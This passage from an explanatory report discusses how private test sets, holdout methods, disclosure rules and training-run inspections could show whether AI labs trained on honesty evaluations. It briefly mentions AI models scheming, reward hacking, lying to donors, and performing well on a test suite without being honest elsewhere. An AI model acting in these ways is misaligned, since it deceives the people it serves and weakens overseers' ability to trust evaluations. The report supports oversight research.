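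For *k* submissions and *n* test items, the Ladder's worst error grows no faster than (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow as fast as √(*k*/*n*). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst error by 10 but the Ladder's bound by about 1.26. Blum and Hardt attacked both systems with random answers to 4,000 hidden yes-or-no questions. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the two systems produced nearly the same ranking.

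The guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator would therefore have to count all of a lab's checkpoints, whatever their names, as one participant's submissions.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, compares results on two sets of data. The analyst can see the training set but not the holdout set. For each query, an algorithm called Thresholdout works as follows:

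1. Compute the average result on each set.
2. If the two are within a threshold of each other, with some random noise added to the threshold, return the training set's result.
3. Otherwise return the holdout set's result with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

If this method were applied to an honesty suite, the lab's practice scenarios would be the training set and the evaluator's private scenarios would be the holdout. If a checkpoint scored 90% in practice and 88% on the private scenarios, the lab would learn only that the two scores roughly agreed. If it scored 72% on the private scenarios, the lab would get a figure close to 72% and use up part of the evaluator's budget. The lab could therefore query the holdout a great many times if it rarely overfitted, but would soon exhaust it if it kept overfitting.

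Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When an analyst used an ordinary holdout both to help choose 500 of the attributes and to measure accuracy, the measured accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the estimate stayed close to 50%.

Both methods protect a test from selection by limiting what a lab can learn from the scores, but they don't protect it from a lab that has the items. A Kaggle contest can show participants the questions because only the answers need to be secret. An honesty scenario has no secret answer, since anyone who reads the charity's spreadsheet knows that the letter should say 61 of 200. If the prompts are in the lab's logs, the lab can train on them directly, even if the scores are hidden or blurred. The guarantees also extend only to new items of the same kind, so a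 score could be accurate for the suite's templates and still be weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

### FrontierMath and ARC

FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, is a private test that a developer could partly see. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it gets only the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know that OpenAI was.

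OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was a "verbal agreement," according to an Epoch AI statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. A commenter there urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. Epoch AI's account gives no reason to think OpenAI broke the promise, but the promise doesn't clearly rule out using FrontierMath scores to choose between checkpoints. The holdout is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on a promise. OpenAI can't reward a model for matching solutions it doesn't have, though it could still try to solve the problems itself. This kind of holdout would be almost useless for a behavioral evaluation, because a lab that has the scenario has everything it needs to train on it.

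ARC Prize divides its hidden tasks by who has handled them. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks, which go to commercial models through the companies' own servers, and 120 fully private tasks, which decide the public competition. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports that ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* requires companies to agree not to retain any data from the semi-private tasks and bars them from using the test to improve a model step by step. The foundation still expects some leakage, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

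The foundation also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Public tasks are easier to prepare for, so a narrowing gap could mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. This is weak evidence by itself, because the gap also narrows when a model can solve nearly everything in both sets. The scores are imprecise too, because the foundation runs each test once and a score near 50% on 120 tasks has a margin of error of about 9 points.

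Neither arrangement stops labs from training on similar tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be trained on, and that training tasks may closely resemble held-out ones.

### Tests that change

Renewal limits how long a leak is useful. LiveBench, a public benchmark, replaces tasks every month with new ones based on recent information, which a model trained earlier can't have seen. But if the questions keep the same form, a lab can still train for it. By Truong and colleagues' reasoning, such a benchmark should work well at first and then face long-term limits. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that most remedies for contamination don't both resist it and keep the test faithful to what it originally measured.

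First Proof, a mathematics test, uses each problem only once. In October 2026, its organizers gave five AI systems ten unpublished research problems, allowed each system 24 hours, and had 30 experts grade the anonymized solutions. Less than two weeks after testing began, they published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, two more than the OpenAI model solved in the previous batch. Solving two more problems is weak evidence of progress, because one batch may be easier than another and, with ten problems, the margin of error on a score of 70% is nearly 30 percentage points.

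Epoch AI has also started testing models on public problems that nobody had solved when the test began. An unsolved problem has no answer to leak, so it doesn't need to be secret. A computer program checks the proofs. People and models have since solved 17 of the problems, but the training data of every model tested ends before the first solution. Behavioral evaluations have no equivalent to unsolved problems, because the honest reply is usually easy to find.

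Secrecy also can't keep a test useful once models can do everything in it. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the one problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated in September 2026.

### Secret tests on secret models

The leading commercial models aren't tested on ARC's most secure tasks. To run a private test on a company's model, either the evaluator sends its prompts to the company's computers or the company hands over its weights. Companies guard their weights closely, so the evaluator nearly always has to reveal its prompts.

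In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The lab wants to protect its weights, training methods and safeguards, while the evaluator wants to protect its test items, and often its methods and metrics, since a lab could build a model simply to meet them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements for outside testing rarely consider the evaluator's need for privacy, and they explore solutions based on cryptography and special hardware.

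Secure hardware, for example, would let the lab and the evaluator load encrypted material into a sealed computer that neither can inspect. The test would run inside it, and only the evaluator would receive the transcripts. This would suit the Ladder or the reusable holdout, because the lab would see its scores but never the prompts. The evaluator would still need proof that the tested model was the one the public uses, since a lab could submit a better-behaved version. The lab also couldn't point out faults in scenarios it never saw. Keeping the prompts secret also leaves open the wider question of how much access evaluators should have, and on what terms.

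### Hidden faults, replication and trust

The main argument against secret tests is that their faults stay secret too. FrontierMath had been in use for about a year and a half by May 2026. That month, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) states that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

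Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public, but OpenAI didn't explain how many of its tasks were broken until 2026, a delay about as long as FrontierMath's. Still, anyone could have checked SWE-bench Verified, while only people with access to FrontierMath could check its problems. AI review makes it cheaper for an evaluator to check a secret test without publishing it. If the evaluator uses a company's model, however, it has to send that company the items. Running a model with downloadable weights on the evaluator's own computers would avoid this.

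Secrecy also makes results hard to replicate. Epoch AI can test any model on the problems OpenAI commissioned and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with other researchers. Outsiders therefore have to trust the evaluator's report, and the evaluator may have interests of its own. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that whoever controls a benchmark gains influence over how people see AI progress, and that people have more reason to try to influence its design as more depends on the scores. ARC Prize Foundation tries to address this by disclosing its donors, giving sponsors no access to hidden tasks, and having an academic panel review its policy, though not each result. First Proof's solution is stronger because anyone can check the problems and the grading after each round, but it has to pay for new problems every time.

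A private test may also measure something different from the public test it replaces. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues simulated a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. They compared each benchmark score with the satisfaction of the customers who most needed what that benchmark tests. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three, including one for clinical reasoning. The private version of that benchmark gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, which the simulated developers were better at, so scores rose even though the models were no more useful to doctors.

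The researchers chose those weights and offer the result as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards. When the private benchmarks had the same weights as the public ones, the pattern disappeared. The simulation also gives little evidence that private tests make developers train more broadly. In the runs where developers followed fixed rules, at least 93% of the change came from the different scoring weights rather than from changes in the models. But those developers couldn't tell which benchmarks were private, so they had no reason to respond to secrecy as Truong and colleagues' game predicts.

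## How could outsiders find out whether a lab trained on their tests?

Suppose a lab reports that its new model scores 90% for honesty on a published test suite. Outside evaluators can look for statistical signs of training on the suite, but the lab could tell them far more by explaining how it prepared the model. If the lab never used the suite, 90% is probably a fair estimate of the model's honesty on similar tasks. If it released whichever of 50 checkpoints scored highest on the suite, the figure is probably a few points too high. If it used the suite's grader as the training reward, the figure may be almost worthless as evidence of honesty on other tasks.

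### What a lab would have to disclose

The question "Did you train on our test?" is too vague, because a lab could truthfully answer no and still have done several of the things in this table.

| Use of the suite | What the lab would need to disclose | What an evaluator could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint | How many checkpoints it scored, and every score | Estimate how much luck raised the best score |
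| Changing the training after a bad result | What it changed, and how many times | Judge how closely the lab fitted its training to the suite |
| Training on look-alike scenarios | How many there were, who wrote them, and some samples | Pick a second test that differs from them |
| Training on the items | Which items, and how often each appeared | Leave those items out of the score |
| Using the suite's grader as the reward | The judge model and its instructions | Score the transcripts again with a different judge |

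The number of checkpoints is the easiest answer to use. In the earlier example, the best of ten equally honest checkpoints scored about three points too high on average. The best of 50 would score about 4.6 points too high, and an evaluator who knows how many checkpoints there were can allow for this. With all 50 scores, the evaluator can also check whether they vary more than they would by chance. If they do, the checkpoints really differ, and luck explains less of the top checkpoint's lead.

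Training tasks that only resemble the test suite are the hardest to disclose, because they are hard to distinguish from ordinary training. A lab may have written thousands of scenarios about pressure to misreport something without thinking of the suite. It may also have bought tasks from a supplier who had read the suite. An evaluator could ask for the training tasks closest to the suite instead of a list of everything similar. Anthropic volunteered something like this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reported that its tests that tempted the model to misbehave closely resembled scenarios from training.

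### What labs promise now

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of leading models increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The first four describe the test rather than how the model was trained. The checks could include one for contamination, but under OpenAI's definition of contamination, a lab would pass if it had used the test scores only to choose between checkpoints.

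Some agreements about particular tests are more explicit, such as OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath and ARC Prize's terms for companies. ARC Prize's terms are better because they cover repeated tuning as well as training on the items. But testing the finished model isn't enough to confirm that a company kept either agreement.

A lab can also formally attest to something an evaluator can't see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) mentions that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A lab could similarly attest that it kept a test suite's items, close variants and grader out of training, and state how many checkpoints it scored on it. This would take little effort and reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor.

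However, an attestation is only as reliable as the lab's knowledge of its own training. Anthropic took a long time to notice the technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training reward. A lab could similarly train on a test suite by mistake and sincerely deny it. The lab should search its training records before signing, and preferably an outsider should check the search.

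### Examining the training run

In *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine training through checkpoint tests, data inspections and process reviews. The proposal is about scheming, which may be easier to detect partway through training than in the finished model, though Apollo is very uncertain about this. The same access would also help an evaluator find out how a lab had used a test suite.

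In a checkpoint test, an evaluator might find that four checkpoints score 70%, 71%, 88% and 89% on the honesty suite, but 70%, 70%, 71% and 72% on a different kind of honesty test that the lab has never seen. With 300 scenarios in each test, the 17-point jump is far too large to be chance. Something between the second and third checkpoints probably taught the model to do well on the suite without making it much more honest elsewhere. The second test being harder is a less likely explanation for the final gap, because the first checkpoint scored 70% on both tests. The scores don't show whether the lab trained the model on the items, on look-alikes or against the grader.

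The lab could run a fixed set of tests itself and return the transcripts, or it could let the evaluator query the checkpoints. Apollo Research thinks labs should start with the first arrangement right away but considers the second strictly more useful, because the evaluator can follow up on surprising results. The first arrangement also makes it harder to keep a test private, because the lab receives all the scenarios at once. Apollo has already done a limited comparison of this kind. Its *Scheming research* page reports that its July 2026 assessment compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints and recent OpenAI models.

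A data inspection would provide the most direct evidence of test use. It covers the example answers given to the model to imitate, the reinforcement learning environments, the reward models, and transcripts of the model's attempts. The evaluator could search for the test suite's items, look through the environments for similar scenarios, and compare the reward model's instructions with those of the suite's grader.

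No evaluator could read all of a leading model's training data. For a pilot, Apollo suggests sharing only the data used between two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently. In the example, this would be the data used between the second and third checkpoints. A lab could also start with an old training run, whose secrets are less valuable. That would reveal the lab's habits but not how it trained its current model.

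Alternatively, the evaluator could write instructions for a judge model. The lab would then run the judge over its own data and report the scores. The judge might, for example, flag every task that puts an assistant under pressure to misstate a known fact. It would probably find many more look-alikes than the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested. The evaluator would have to trust the lab to include all its data. Apollo also expects that the evaluator would need to see some raw data to improve the instructions, perhaps only the highest-scoring examples.

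In a process review, the lab shares a record of the changes it made during training and what prompted each one. This is the best way to learn how many versions the lab tried and how it responded to bad results, since the training data may not show either. For example, a lab that notices reward hacking might repair the faulty grader and return to an earlier checkpoint, or it might add examples of good behavior to cover up the problem. Apollo points out that each response can be reasonable on its own even if together they optimize the model against whatever the lab is watching.

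The lab supplies the record and has a reason to understate how often it made such changes. An evaluator could look for gaps by comparing the record with the dates of saved checkpoints and test runs. Apollo is more worried that nobody knows how much of this optimization is acceptable.

### Trade secrets

Labs object that this kind of access exposes some of their most valuable information. In response, Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk from information that fits in a few sentences. Training data and chains of thought are mostly valuable in bulk, so an evaluator can analyze them on the lab's own computers, with limits on how much data can leave. An algorithm or the source of a dataset can be described in a few sentences, and once an evaluator has learned it, only a confidentiality agreement offers much protection. Apollo notes that financial auditors and chip factories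 already handle such secrets for competing clients.

The objection is strongest against data inspections. A process review requires much less technical detail, some of which the lab could remove before sharing the record. Checkpoint tests require the lab to share little beyond the model's answers and reasoning. Even an evaluator who inspects everything may need to publish only one sentence, such as "The lab did not train on this suite or use its grader."

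Evaluators already have procedures for keeping labs' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. METR shares its own tasks and methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work.

Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. It matches each type of access with its own risks and safeguards, such as time limits, instead of treating access as all or nothing. The paper was written for the British defense institute RUSI, with support from Google, and draws on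 workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because asking a lab to search its training data for a private scenario may mean revealing the scenario. According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favors openness about methods but would withhold sensitive test material, partly to avoid contamination. The sealed computers that Bucknall and colleagues discuss could hold both the training data and the private test and report only the matches. The evaluator could instead send the lab coded fingerprints of short passages from the test, which would be simpler but would find only exact copies.

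### How much access is enough?

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, each combining a type of access to the model with an amount of information about it. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, but an evaluator's level also affects what they could learn about whether a lab trained on a test.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Possible evidence of training on a test |
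|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers | Broad topics, including the subjects of safety training | A gap between the suite and another test |
| AL2 | Partial access to internals, such as word probabilities | More detail, mainly about material with dangerous uses | Signs of memorized text |
| AL3 | Full access to internal activity | A detailed breakdown, with controlled searches | Items and look-alikes in the data |

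They class access to checkpoints as black-box access, the shallowest kind, because the evaluator still sees only the model's answers and perhaps its reasoning. An evaluator could therefore find a suspicious jump in scores without access to the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues likewise place full training data at the highest level of access. Neither word probabilities nor a list of topics would reveal whether a lab had trained with a test suite's grader, so an evaluator testing for honesty should ask about graders separately.

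Time is also a constraint. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who note that extra information is less useful when evaluators have no time to use it. Training-run assessments could ease some of this time pressure, because evaluators can do much of the work during training, without delaying the release.

### What the EU's Code requires

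The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes several relevant rules for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies sign the code voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The most useful rule forbids "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the outside evaluator expressly agrees. A lab that obeyed it could not collect private scenarios from the tests of its own checkpoints. The rule doesn't help with a published suite, which the lab can download, and it doesn't stop a lab from reading the evaluator's report and writing similar scenarios. An evaluator might also find it awkward to refuse permission to a lab whose cooperation it needs.

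Signatories must also ensure that their model evaluations have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate and free of methodological faults. The glossary to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that contains these rules, lists "preventing use of test data in training" as one way to show this. It is one example among many, alongside large samples and repeated runs, so the Code does not strictly ban training on test data. A lab that trained only on look-alikes could also argue that it had used no test data. The Code separately requires external validity, which is how well results predict behavior outside the test. Training on look-alikes threatens external validity most directly, but the glossary's examples are about the test environment, not the model's training.

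The Code comes closest to requiring disclosure in its rules for the reports companies send to the EU's AI Office. Each company must describe the limits of its safety measures, such as when training on examples of bad behavior makes later cases harder to identify. A lab that had trained on charity letters and similar scenarios would have good reason to mention here that its honesty tests had become less reliable. Companies must also update their reports if they have reasonable grounds to think new developments have seriously undermined the external validity of their evaluations.

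These rules give the AI Office grounds to ask how a lab used tests, but none of them requires a lab to list the outside tests it trained on. Even if the AI Office finds out, the evaluator who wrote a test may not, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary. Another rule lets evaluators ask for relevant training data, but only "as appropriate," and Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice.

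### Who would ask, and who would answer?

An evaluator may hesitate to press a lab about its training. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that third parties who depend on AI companies for continuing business have a reason to assess them favorably. Under the Code's definition, an evaluator that depends financially on the company is not independent. But even an evaluator who takes no money from the lab needs access to its next model, and could lose that access by publicly questioning how the lab trained the last one.

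Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a larger role for publicly accountable bodies when both companies and third parties have conflicting incentives. Their argument is about who should write tests, but it applies at least as well to inspecting training. A government institute doesn't need a lab's business, but like other evaluators, it depends on the lab's cooperation if its access is voluntary. Apollo's proposal also deserves some caution because Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself.

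Labs have a good reason to train on any test that exposes a fault. UK AISI explains that one purpose of outside testing is to give developers feedback they can use to improve their safeguards. A lab that learns its model lies to donors should address the problem, and the scenario that revealed it is an obvious place to start. A strict ban on training on outside tests could leave users with a less honest model. It would be better to let labs train on some tests and require them to report it.

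An honest report can make a lab look worse than a silent competitor. Suppose three labs' models each score 90% on an honesty suite. The first lab didn't use the suite in training, the second trained on look-alikes, and the third used the suite's grader as a reward. Readers who knew this would estimate the models' true honesty at 88%, 80% and 72%. If every lab says nothing, readers can only assume the average, 80%, for each. The first lab then gains by disclosing that it never used the suite. That disclosure lowers the average for the other two to 76%, so the second lab gains by admitting to look-alikes, and readers can work out what the third lab did.

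Readers can create this pressure by refusing to give silent labs the benefit of the doubt, but only if outsiders can check what labs disclose. Otherwise, all three labs could claim that they had never used the suite. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every claim, because a lab that didn't know which ones they would choose would risk being caught whenever it lied.
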